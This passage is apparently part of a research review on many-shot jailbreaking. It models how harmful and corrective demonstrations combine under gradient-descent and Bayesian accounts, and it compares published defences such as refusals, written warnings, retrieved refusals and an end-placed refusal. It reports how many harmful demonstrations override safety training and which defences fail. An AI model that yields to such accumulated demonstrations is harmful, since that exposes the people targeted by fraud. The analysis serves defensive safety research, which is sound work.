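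Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs of current models such as Gemma, Llama and Falcon. To test it, they ran a Gemma 3 model with a prompt, recorded the output of every layer, calculated the matching weight changes, and then ran the changed model without the prompt. At high numerical precision, the changed model produced the same token as the original model with the prompt every time. At the lower precision common in practice, it matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable formula raised that to 100%. The outputs also matched when they tested Falcon.

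The equivalence holds in language models that people use, but it is little evidence about whether they learn by gradient descent. The result of Dherin and colleagues holds for any prompt and nearly any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, so we can't use it to distinguish learning from any other effect of context. The implicit update also differs for every token the model processes, unlike a change made by fine-tuning, and calculating it requires running the model with the prompt first. Goldwaser and colleagues say that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this procedure when it reads a prompt.

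Dherin and colleagues write the implicit updates as steps of gradient descent, one for each token of the prompt. But they acknowledge that any series of changes to a matrix can be written this way, by choosing for each step a loss whose gradient is the change at that step. Because this loss is defined from a change that has already happened, it can't predict what a demonstration will do.

They give two reasons to think the equivalence is more than algebra. First, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the implicit updates add up to exactly one batch gradient step on the squared error, as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Second, in a one-layer softmax transformer trained on regression problems, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning and reduced the error at a similar rate. This second result is the best reply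 so far to the algebra objection, but it comes from the kind of toy problem that Shen and colleagues consider a poor guide to language models. The tests on Gemma and Falcon don't show that the resemblance extends to language models, because the equivalence would hold there whether or not the updates resembled training.

### Would good examples cancel bad ones?

If in-context learning were gradient descent, whether corrective demonstrations undid harmful ones would depend on the version of gradient descent and on where the model started.

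As an illustration, a single weight, w, can represent the assistant that should refuse to write fake bank messages. The assistant refuses at w = −1, where safety training has left it, and complies at w = +1. A harmful example has a target y of +1, and a corrective example has a target of −1. The loss is ½(w − y)², so the gradient is w − y. The step size is 0.1, and the assistant gets eight examples of each kind.

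If the assistant adds up all the gradients at the starting value of w, each harmful example has a gradient of −2 and each corrective example has a gradient of zero, because w already fits the corrective examples. The harmful examples move w up by 0.1 × 8 × 2 = 1.6, to 0.6, and the corrective examples don't move it, however many there are.

If the assistant updates w after each example, each step moves w a tenth of the way from its current value to that example's target. Eight harmful examples bring w to about 0.14. Eight corrective examples after them bring it back to about −0.51, because there is now a large error to correct. If the corrective examples come first, there is no error to correct, so they leave w unchanged. The harmful examples then bring it to about 0.14, the same value as without the corrective examples.

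The table adds two other rules. One averages the gradients instead of adding them, as the formula for regression does. The other finds the w with the lowest total loss and is closest to what Akyürek and colleagues saw in their trained transformer.

| How the assistant uses the examples | w after 8 harmful examples only | w after 8 harmful and 8 corrective examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up all gradients at the start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
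| Averages all gradients at the start | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| One step per example, harmful first | 0.14 | −0.51 |
| One step per example, corrective first | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Finds the lowest total loss | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No rule brings w back to −1. Averaging removes half of the harmful shift, but only by dilution: any eight examples that the assistant already got right would have done the same. (Softmax attention can also dilute, since its weights have to add up to one.)

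Harmful and corrective examples cancel exactly if w starts at zero, because their gradients are then −1 and +1, which sum to zero in a batch step. The proof that one gradient step is optimal assumes this starting point, and the layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained also behaved as if they started near zero. The strongest results for the gradient account therefore describe a learner with no initial preference. A safety-trained model has a strong prior in favour of refusal, so the two gradients are no longer equal and opposite.

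The theorem on implicit updates by Dherin and colleagues doesn't show that in-context learning is reversible. Under the theorem, harmful and corrective demonstrations cancel for a given token only if the attention output is the same with both sets in the prompt as with neither. The theorem gives no reason to expect that adding a refusal to the prompt would have this effect.

How reversible the shift looks also depends on whether correction means getting the assistant to usually refuse again or returning it fully to its starting point. When eight harmful examples come first, two corrective ones are enough to bring w from 0.14 to just below zero, where the assistant leans towards refusal again. Bringing w within 0.05 of its starting point takes 30 corrective examples, nearly four times the number of harmful ones.

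Language models train on the negative log-probability of the right answer instead of on squared error, but the same imbalance appears. If refusing and complying are the only options, each example shifts the log-odds in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the option not shown in the example. Claude 2.0's refusal rate on requests for deception, for instance, fell from 99.6% to 27.3% as harmful demonstrations accumulated. At the first rate, an example of compliance would shift the log-odds about 250 times as much as an example of refusal (0.996 versus 0.004). At the second, an example of refusal would shift them nearly three times as much as one of compliance. These are predictions from the formula, and they assume that the model recalculates its errors as it reads. If it calculated them all at the start, the effect of the examples of refusal would stay small.

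The gradient account alone therefore doesn't imply that corrective demonstrations are as strong as harmful ones. Its batch version predicts that order makes no difference, while its step-by-step version predicts that whatever comes last has the advantage. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the account to many-shot jailbreaking and assumes that harmful and corrective shifts add together, but the position of the corrective demonstration made a large difference in its experiments. An effect of order wouldn't confirm the step-by-step version, since a model might give more weight to recent text for other reasons. But if that version is even roughly right, corrective demonstrations in a company's system prompt are poorly placed, because they come before anything the user writes. In the one-weight example, corrective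 demonstrations have no effect when they come first.

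## How do good and bad examples add up in one prompt?

The gradient account doesn't clearly predict how many corrective demonstrations it takes to cancel 256 harmful ones. A rival account, which treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference, comes closer to predicting a number. On this view, a model has learned many ways of behaving from its training text, and each demonstration in a prompt is evidence about which one applies. In the simplest version, the evidence adds up, so equal numbers of equally informative good and bad examples cancel out. Experiments with mixed prompts have produced less simple results.

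### Demonstrations as evidence

Suppose the company's assistant has two modes. In the compliant mode it writes 90% of the fake bank messages that people request, and in the safe mode it writes 1%. Safety training has set the odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the safe mode. By Bayes' theorem, each example in the prompt multiplies the odds of the compliant mode by the example's probability in that mode divided by its probability in the safe mode. An example of compliance is 90 times as likely in the compliant mode (0.9 ÷ 0.01), so two of them multiply the odds by 8,100, from 1,000 to 1 against the compliant mode to about 8 to 1 in favour.

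Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a general law. Let ρ be the prior probability of the compliant mode, p the probability of a compliant answer in that mode, and r its probability in the safe mode. After n harmful demonstrations,

P(compliant mode) = ρpⁿ / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)rⁿ)

The next answer complies with probability p in the compliant mode and r in the safe mode. Weighting each by the probability of its mode gives

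P(next answer complies) = (ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)rⁿ⁺¹) / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)rⁿ)

As n grows, the terms in r become negligible, and the probability approaches p however small ρ was. In log-odds, the first formula is a straight line:

log-odds of the compliant mode = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) + n log(p / r)

Real models learn much more slowly than this, so Arora and colleagues multiply n by an efficiency factor that they fit to the data. With a factor of 0.02, the assistant would reach even odds after about 77 harmful demonstrations.

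Because the line is straight, safety training that changes only the prior gives limited protection. If training lowered the initial odds of the compliant mode from a thousand to one against to a million to one against, the number of harmful demonstrations needed would only double, to about 154.

Good and bad examples can also differ in strength. A refusal is 9.9 times as likely in the safe mode (0.99 ÷ 0.1), while a compliant answer is 90 times as likely in the compliant mode (0.9 ÷ 0.01). A refusal therefore shifts the log-odds by 2.3 and a compliant answer shifts them by 4.5, so it takes about two refusals to cancel one compliant answer. Compliance is stronger evidence because the safe mode almost never complies, while the compliant mode sometimes refuses. If the compliant mode never refused, a single refusal would rule it out.

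### What instruction tuning changes

Arora and colleagues used their law to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning (the Base and Instruct versions). They filled each model's context window with demonstrations and recorded the probability of the demonstrated answer after each one. Some prompts showed compliance with harmful requests, and others showed answers that fit an unsafe personality.

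Instruct had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviour than Base, but with enough demonstrations the posterior (the probability after reading them) approached its maximum in both. Instruction tuning had made the behaviour rarer at the start but no harder to teach through the prompt. Anil and colleagues similarly found that more safety training shifted the starting level of the power law but hardly changed its exponent.

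Heavier training may change more than a model's prior. Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on text from five artificial sources, then fine-tuned them on one of the five. Light fine-tuning shifted the prior towards that source but left the models able to imitate the other four. Heavier fine-tuning weakened that ability too, and larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, changed what the models knew about all five sources. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning in real models may use too little compute, relative to the original training, to have such an effect.

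Confidence in these priors depends on how well the Bayesian law fits, and other curves fit about as well. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, against 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law predicted better in the small artificial models. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it had an error of 0.049 on the rest, against 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues say the models' behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian reading, but that they haven't proved it. The prior for unsafe behaviour is therefore one interpretation of a curve, and nobody measured it inside the model.

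### A formula for the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added two things to the straight line. One is a discount for later demonstrations. The other is activation steering, in which a researcher adds a list of numbers to a model's internal state while it runs, to push it towards a behaviour. Their formula gives the log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour, so with harmful demonstrations a higher value is worse:

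log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- m is the strength of the steering, which is zero in ordinary use, and a is how far one unit of it moves the log-odds.
- b is the log-odds with no steering and no demonstrations, in other words the prior.
- N is the number of demonstrations, and γ sets how much evidence they carry.
- α sets how quickly further demonstrations lose value.

If α were zero, evidence would grow in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations, as in the law of Arora and colleagues. At α = 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues took this discount from the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, and Bayes' theorem alone doesn't imply it. In the controlled test in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), evidence grew in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations that identified the task. Demonstrations of one personality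 may partly repeat one another, which could explain some of the discount.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five traits and beliefs, such as psychopathy, narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They varied the steering strength and included up to 128 demonstrations in the prompt, all showing the trait. For each trait, they fitted a, b, γ and α to the model's average answers, leaving out a few steering strengths at a time and predicting the results for those. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

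Setting the log-odds to zero gives the crossover point, the number of demonstrations at which the behaviour becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and at 0.91 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The formula also fitted Llama 3.1 70B, although that model took on the personas after only a few demonstrations.

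The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. The held-out data used new steering strengths but the same numbers of demonstrations as the data used for fitting, so the test doesn't show that the formula can predict the effect of 500 demonstrations from the effect of 50. Much of the data also lies on a long plateau near 100%, where many S-shaped curves would fit well.

### Adding corrective demonstrations

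Suppose the company's assistant has b = −6, γ = 0.75 and α = 0.5, with no steering. Without demonstrations, it writes the fake bank message 0.25% of the time. With 64 harmful demonstrations, the evidence is 0.75 × 8 = 6, which raises the log-odds to zero, and the assistant writes the message 50% of the time. With 256, the evidence is 0.75 × 16 = 12, the log-odds are +6, and it writes the message 99.75% of the time.

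Now add M corrective demonstrations. Assume that each counts as strongly against the behaviour as a harmful one counts for it, and that the discount depends on the total number of demonstrations:

log-odds = b + γ(N − M) / (N + M)^0.5

This extension is an assumption made for the example, not an experimental result. It follows from the general likelihood in an appendix by Bigelow and colleagues, but they tested only prompts whose demonstrations all showed the same behaviour. Another assumption is that the two kinds of demonstration are discounted separately, which gives b + γ(√N − √M). The table shows the probability of the fake message under both rules for prompts with 256 harmful demonstrations.

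| Corrective demonstrations | One discount for the total | Separate discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.75% | 99.75% |
| 64 | 89% | 50% |
| 104 | 50% | 16% |
| 172 | 5% | 2% |
| 256 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

With one discount, about 104 corrective demonstrations lower the rate of the behaviour to 50%, and about 172 lower it to 5%. With separate discounts, those numbers fall to 64 and about 142. Either way, restoring the original level takes all 256. With one discount, the last 84 lower the rate from 5% to 0.25%, which for a company that receives a million such requests a year would mean 2,500 fake messages instead of 50,000.

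Under the first rule, the earliest corrective demonstrations also have a disproportionate effect. If a prompt contains 256 harmful demonstrations and no corrective ones, adding a corrective demonstration moves the log-odds three times as far as adding another harmful one. The corrective demonstration supplies opposing evidence, and it also lengthens the prompt, which increases the discount on every demonstration already there.

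The same formula applies if fine-tuning has damaged the model. Suppose the prompt contains no harmful demonstrations, but fine-tuning has set b to +3, so the assistant writes the message 95% of the time. Then 16 corrective demonstrations bring the rate down to 50%, about 63 bring it down to 5%, and 144 bring it back to 0.25%.

A harmful prompt with 144 harmful demonstrations can also put the undamaged assistant at +3. Reaching even odds then takes about 37 corrective demonstrations, and reaching 5% takes about 83. So the formula predicts that the damaged model is easier to correct at first, because its prompt contains no harmful demonstrations to compete with the corrective ones. This assumes that fine-tuning changed only the prior. If it had also halved γ, so that the model learned half as much from corrective demonstrations, reaching even odds would take 64 of them and reaching 5% would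 take about 251. Arora and colleagues' results with artificial models suggest that light fine-tuning changes mainly the prior and heavy fine-tuning changes more.

### Doubts about the Bayesian account

A formula that uses only the counts N and M assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter. This assumption, called exchangeability, also underlies Bayesian inference about repeated independent events. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a consequence of it. If a model sees 50 coin flips and then invents some more, the invented flips add no information about the coin. Averaged over many repetitions, the model's prediction for the next flip should therefore be the same as before it invented them.

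Falck and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. The predictions mostly held steady, as they should, when the models generated 25 coin flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They drifted more often when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with new data than a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

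The experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and Falck and colleagues acknowledge that their small, artificial datasets are a limitation. Their result rules out exact Bayesian inference, but a model could fail the test and still roughly follow the log-odds formula. The drift could still matter in practice because an assistant's earlier replies become part of its prompt, so its behaviour might change over a long conversation even if nobody added new demonstrations.

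Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found a more favourable result in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They gave models 100 flips of a coin that changed halfway from 75% heads to 25% heads, which is a simple version of harmful demonstrations followed by corrective ones. The models' predictions followed the change much like those of a Bayesian learner that gradually forgets old flips. The best-fitting learner multiplies its earlier counts of heads and tails by a number slightly below one before adding each new flip.

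Forgetting could greatly reduce the number of corrective demonstrations needed. If the multiplier were 0.95, earlier examples would lose half their weight after about 14 new ones, so 14 corrective demonstrations at the end of a prompt would balance any number of harmful ones before them. The multiplier for harmful demonstrations is probably much closer to one, at least in some models. In Claude 2.0, attack success rates were still rising between 128 and 205 demonstrations, which couldn't happen if the model had forgotten nearly all but the last few dozen.

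Two prompts that produce the same behaviour can also respond differently to new evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 64 coin flips, either written out one by one or summarised as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new flips and measured how far the predictions moved. An ideal observer would treat the old evidence as worth 64 flips in either form. The models treated it as worth 20 to 53 flips when written out and 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than those with 8 billion. The models were accurate only when they first reasoned their way to the counts and wrote them down, which made both forms worth 58 to 67 flips.

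If the same holds for conduct, a developer can't judge a corrective prompt only by how the model behaves right after reading it. A written instruction and a set of demonstrations might both reduce the rate of fake messages to 5%, but a handful of harmful demonstrations might then undo the effect of only one of them.

### Measurements of mixed prompts

Coin flips are very different from harmful requests, but two studies mixed good and bad material in prompts closer to real use. They found that the effects didn't simply add up.

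In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave small models a question with 20 retrieved passages and varied the share of bad passages from 0% to 95%. The bad passages contained fake news, false statements, hate speech or private information. The researchers rotated the passages through all positions so that the order wouldn't affect the results. Response quality is the average of two GPT-4o scores, one for agreement with a reference answer and one for freedom from bad content. In a separate test, two models wrote code using sample code that contained a varying share of errors.

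| Model | No bad material | 5% bad | 50% bad | 95% bad | Part of the total loss that came in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 46% |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (code) | 100 | 90 | 65 | 38 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B (code) | 97 | 95 | 87 | 76 | 10% |

The first step caused more than an equal share of the total loss in all five models. If every step did equal damage, the first would cause about 5%, but in Qwen2, a single bad passage among 20 caused nearly half. The percentages in the last column are rough because the scores vary by a few points from one step to the next.

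Wang and colleagues describe this pattern with the Rescorla–Wagner model, a theory from the 1970s of how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome. The theory holds that an animal learns most when the outcome is most surprising. In their adaptation, V is the probability that a model bases its answer on one type of content, and another passage of that type raises V by

ΔV = k(1 − V)

where k is roughly constant as long as the total number of passages stays the same. When V is near zero, a passage has almost its full effect, k. When V is already 0.8, the effect is a fifth of that.

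The log-odds formula predicts that the probability of bad behaviour changes most steeply near even odds, whereas Wang and colleagues found the steepest change at the first bad passage. With 20 passages and the numbers from the worked example, swapping one good passage for a bad one would raise the formula's probability from about 0.009% to 0.012%. Even if the assistant had no preference to begin with (b = 0), the probability would rise only from 3.4% to 4.7%.

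Part of the conflict probably comes from what they measured. An answer can draw on 19 good passages and still repeat one falsehood, so its quality can fall without the model switching from one behavior to another. The passages were also reference material rather than examples of how to behave. That difference mattered greatly in Liu and colleagues' experiment on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where bad advice had almost no effect when it appeared as documents. Wang and colleagues' curve is therefore better evidence about contaminated search results than about many-shot jailbreaking.

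Their equation is symmetrical, so the first good passage in an otherwise bad prompt should help as much as the first bad passage in a good one hurts, which would be encouraging for correction. But the tests stopped at 95% bad material, so they don't show what one good passage adds to a prompt with none. Phi-2's quality score fell from 63.3 to 52.5 as the share of good passages shrank from 25% to 5%, so the last few good passages seem to have mattered more to this model than those in the middle of the range.

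Wang and colleagues also compared a corrective instruction with fine-tuning, using three good passages and two bad ones. When the bad passages were fake news, Qwen2 scored 51.2 for freedom from bad content. A warning in the prompt that some passages might be inappropriate raised the score to 52.6, while fine-tuning the model to judge each passage before answering raised it to 82.0. The warning helped more in some other cases. When the bad passages contained false statements, it raised Llama 3.2's score from 56.4 to 70.6, but fine-tuning raised the score to 99.6. However, a one-sentence warning is a weak test of prompting, and Wang and colleagues didn't try corrective demonstrations.

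In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) mixed harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant answers a harmless request, and then tested four models on 1,404 harmful requests. The experiment tests whether examples add up, because the theories predict different effects for a benign example. It doesn't directly test correction, because none of the demonstrations showed a refusal.

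An assistant that complies with everything and one that refuses only harmful requests would both answer a harmless question, so benign demonstrations don't help distinguish the two. Under plain Bayesian updating, adding them should therefore have no effect. Under the log-odds formula with a single discount based on the total number of demonstrations, they should dilute the harmful ones. In the worked example, adding 64 benign demonstrations to 64 harmful ones would cut the probability of a fake message from 50% to 15%.

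Dai and Patel fitted the log-odds of compliance to the logarithms of the two counts. From their coefficients one can work out what 63 benign demonstrations do when the number of harmful ones stays the same:

| Model | Effect of 63 benign demonstrations on the odds of complying |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | multiplied by 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | multiplied by 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | no significant change |
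| GPT-OSS 20B | multiplied by 1.14 |

Gemma and Llama fit the discounted formula better, and OLMo fits plain Bayesian updating. GPT-OSS fits neither, though the effect was small and the model also hardly responded to harmful demonstrations.

After 48 benign and 16 harmful demonstrations, Llama complied with harmful requests about 10 percentage points less often than with an empty prompt. Dilution can't fully explain this, because it can weaken the effect of harmful demonstrations but can't make a model safer than it was with no demonstrations. Ordinary helpful answers seem to have acted as evidence against harmful compliance. Dai and Patel suggest that such answers reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. The order of the examples also mattered in every model except GPT-OSS, by up to 35 percentage points, which no formula based only on counts can explain.

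The effect of benign demonstrations also changed during training. Dai and Patel tested OLMo at three stages, keeping the harmful demonstrations the same. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, benign demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and 63 of them raised the odds by nearly half. This effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation and didn't return in the final version. The supervised model had apparently generalised from helpful answers to harmless questions to helping with any request.

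## Can a corrective prompt undo a harmful context?

In the models tested so far, a corrective prompt can undo most of the effect of harmful demonstrations if it comes in the right place. Refusals placed before a long run of harmful demonstrations had little effect. Text placed after the user's request had much more, and in one experiment a single refusal there cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. It isn't clear, though, that the model in that experiment was still answering the harmful request.

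### Refusals ahead of the harmful demonstrations

Wei and colleagues tested harmful and corrective demonstrations in the same study. They gave GPT-4 and three open models with 7 billion parameters each harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500. Ten harmful demonstrations raised the attack success rate on Vicuna, one of the open models, from 1% to 87%. GPT-4's rate rose from 0% to 81% with 20 demonstrations.

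Most of the tests of corrective demonstrations used other kinds of attack. When the attack added an optimised string of characters to each request, two example refusals in the prompt cut its success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 4%. When a second model kept rewriting the request, two refusals cut the rate from 20% to 2% on GPT-4, but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna. The refusals also helped less when the attacker optimised the string with them already in the prompt, and the average rate for the three open models fell only from 65% to 40%.

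One test put both opposing kinds of demonstration in the same prompt to Vicuna. The prompt contained one or two refusals, then the harmful demonstrations, then the request, as if a developer had supplied the refusals and a user the rest. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Refusals placed first | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 harmful demonstrations | 10 harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
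| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

After a single harmful demonstration, two refusals brought Vicuna back to its original 1%. Ten harmful demonstrations shifted its log-odds by about 6.5, and two refusals reversed 1.7 of that shift, roughly a quarter. Nearly all of the 1.7 came from the first refusal. With five harmful demonstrations, two refusals reversed less than a tenth of the shift. These results are too irregular to establish how many refusals offset a given number of harmful demonstrations. But they are evidence against the simplest step-by-step gradient account, the one-weight example, in which refusals that come first have no effect.

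Wei and colleagues also proved a theorem about how many demonstrations are enough. They treat the model as a mixture of a harmful way of answering, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. Each demonstration favours its own side by at least Δ in log-odds. To bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the fully safe level, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

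refusals. Replacing 1 − λ with λ gives the number of harmful demonstrations that will bring the model equally close to the fully harmful level. With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 1, six refusals or 13 harmful demonstrations are enough.

Wei and colleagues point out that this fits their experiments, which used one or two refusals but many more harmful demonstrations. However, the theorem covers only prompts that contain just refusals or just harmful demonstrations. It requires fewer refusals because the model starts out safe, and that advantage disappears once harmful demonstrations have shifted the model. Under the same assumptions, if every demonstration shifts the log-odds by exactly Δ, undoing the harmful demonstrations takes one refusal for each.

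Anil and colleagues tried the same defence on Claude 2.0 against much longer attacks. They recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and put all 20 exchanges ahead of prompts with 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. With 205 demonstrations, the refusals cut the attack success rate from 61% to 54%, a shift of 0.3 in log-odds. The effect was similarly small with fewer demonstrations.

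(The main text of their paper gives these as rates for requests about deception, while the appendix describes 256 test questions from all the categories of harm. The appendix is probably right. In their main experiment, the rate at 205 demonstrations was 73% for deception and averaged 59% over the four categories.)

That test used ten times as many harmful demonstrations as refusals, so more refusals might have worked better. Anil and colleagues acknowledge this, but they consider a defence impractical if it has to grow with the attack. The developer writes the system prompt before knowing how much harmful text a user will paste in.

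### Written warnings

A second defence in the same experiment used no examples. Anil and colleagues put a paragraph before the harmful demonstrations, warning Claude 2.0 that the coming question might be an attempt to trick it and that it was free to refuse. They added that the question might also be harmless, so the model should consider the intent behind it. After the final request, they put a one-sentence reminder to reply only if doing so didn't conflict with its principles.

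With 205 harmful demonstrations, the two warnings cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. They reduced the odds of compliance by a factor of about 77, compared with 1.3 for the 20 refusals. The warnings are the strongest published correction of a many-shot prompt on Claude 2.0, and a developer can use them without knowing how long the attack is.

Anil and colleagues didn't test either warning alone, so the closing sentence may account for nearly all of the effect. They also didn't measure over-refusal, and they call for future research on how much the warnings reduce the model's usefulness.

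The method closely resembles Self-Reminder, an earlier defence that wraps the user's request in a safety reminder, according to *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). In tests by Wei and colleagues, a reminder of this kind did worse than refusals. Against the optimised string, it cut Vicuna's rate from 60% to 39%, while two refusals cut it to 4%. But Wei and colleagues put their reminder only in the system message, whereas Anil and colleagues also put a warning after the request. Both results could therefore be right if the position of the text makes much of the difference.

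### Refusals that match the attack

A fixed set of example refusals may fail because the examples look nothing like the attack. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a system that picks examples for each request. A separate model searches a pool of about 50,000 harmful requests with refusals for those most similar to the user's message, and the system adds those exchanges to the prompt. When developers discover a new attack, they can add a few dozen refusals of it to the pool without changing the model's weights.

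In a preliminary study of three attacks that disguise a harmful request, four matched examples brought the average attack success rate on Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral below 10%. In a later test, four examples lowered the average only from 55.9% to 16.2%. These averages leave out the attack that was easiest to stop, which translates requests into Marathi and succeeded only 13% of the time even without a defence. With that attack included, the main results average about 10%.

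The experiment closest to many-shot jailbreaking used 50 harmful demonstrations.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 32.8% | 69.0% | 45.4% |
| Written reminder | 9.8% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 21.3% |
| Fixed refusals | 14.5% | 23.8% | 22.5% | 20.3% |
| Matched refusals with instructions | 0.5% | 14.0% | 7.8% | 7.4% |

Matching seems to help, but the last two rows differ in more than their examples. The system's prompt also includes a written instruction to be safe and ethical before the examples, and another after them to answer the query in that way. Chen, Wei and colleagues didn't test these instructions alone. A written reminder by itself more than halved the average rate in the same experiment, so the instructions could account for a good part of the improvement.

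The matched refusals hardly changed the models' scores in mathematics and general knowledge. But those tests don't include harmless requests that look harmful, where over-refusal would show up first. For example, if a user asked how to recognise a fake bank message, the prompt would probably include four refusals about bank fraud, because those are the most similar entries in the pool.

### One refusal after the request

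Wei and colleagues suggested in passing that a developer could put the safe demonstrations after the conversation instead of before it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the 2026 paper that applies the gradient account to jailbreaking. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one fixed exchange after the user's request. In it, a user asks how to bypass security checks, and the assistant apologises, declines, and tells the user to follow security guidelines.

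Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared SafeEnd with several other defences, including ten refusals in the style of Wei and colleagues. Two more, MTSA and MUSE, are safety training methods that use simulated attacks over several turns of conversation. The table gives attack success rates for many-shot prompts with requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
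|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| Ten refusals | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| MTSA (training) | 28.0% | 16.5% | not tested | not tested |
| MUSE (training) | 25.0% | 14.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

A single refusal in the prompt thus beat two kinds of fine-tuning that took 5.5 and 4.2 hours on the Llama model. The comparison is lopsided because the two methods didn't use the same examples and the trained defences weren't aimed specifically at many-shot prompts. Still, it shows that prompting can reach the same final level as some real safety training.

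SafeEnd also did well on over-refusal. The next table shows how often the two open models refused harmless requests from XSTest, whose questions sound harmful, and OKTest, whose questions are more ordinary.

| Model and test | No defence | MUSE | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, XSTest | 9.0% | 28.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1, OKTest | 8.0% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5, XSTest | 19.3% | 25.6% | 19.7% |
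| Qwen2.5, OKTest | 1.6% | 11.6% | 3.2% |

MUSE made Llama refuse about three times as many of the harmless XSTest questions, while SafeEnd left the refusal rate almost unchanged. SafeEnd also reduced Llama's general ability only slightly. Its average score over seven tests fell from 33.9 to 33.6 with SafeEnd, compared with 32.1 after MUSE and 31.3 after MTSA.

The same refusal worked much better at the end of the prompt than earlier in it. Llama's attack success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end. The pattern was the same for requests from AdvBench (69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5%) and for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation (71.5%, 55.8% and 0.0%).

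SafeEnd remained effective against longer attacks. As the number of harmful demonstrations rose from 32 to 256, the rate with SafeEnd never exceeded 4.2% for Llama or 3.5% for Qwen. It never exceeded 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, whose rates without a defence reached 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 demonstrations.

This test is weaker than it looks because the attack grew only slightly stronger over that range. Without the defense, Qwen's compliance rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, only a 2.3-fold increase in the odds of compliance. Llama's peaked at 64 demonstrations and then fell. The prompts also seem to have been short. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report an average of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, while the longest prompts in the Claude 2.0 experiments had nearly 70,000.

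The paper also gives conflicting numbers of harmful demonstrations for its main result. The main table's caption gives 32, but the text places Llama's 63.5% at 64. Qwen's 39.5% is in the same table, but the text describes a steady rise from 22.0% at 32 demonstrations to 39.5% at 256. The table may therefore show each model's highest rate at any number of demonstrations. The ranking of the defences would still hold if every row used the same prompts, but the number of demonstrations that SafeEnd overcame remains uncertain.

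### Placement, wording and number

The defences differ in several ways at once, so the last column of this table puts their effects on one scale by showing how far each correction moved the log-odds towards refusal.

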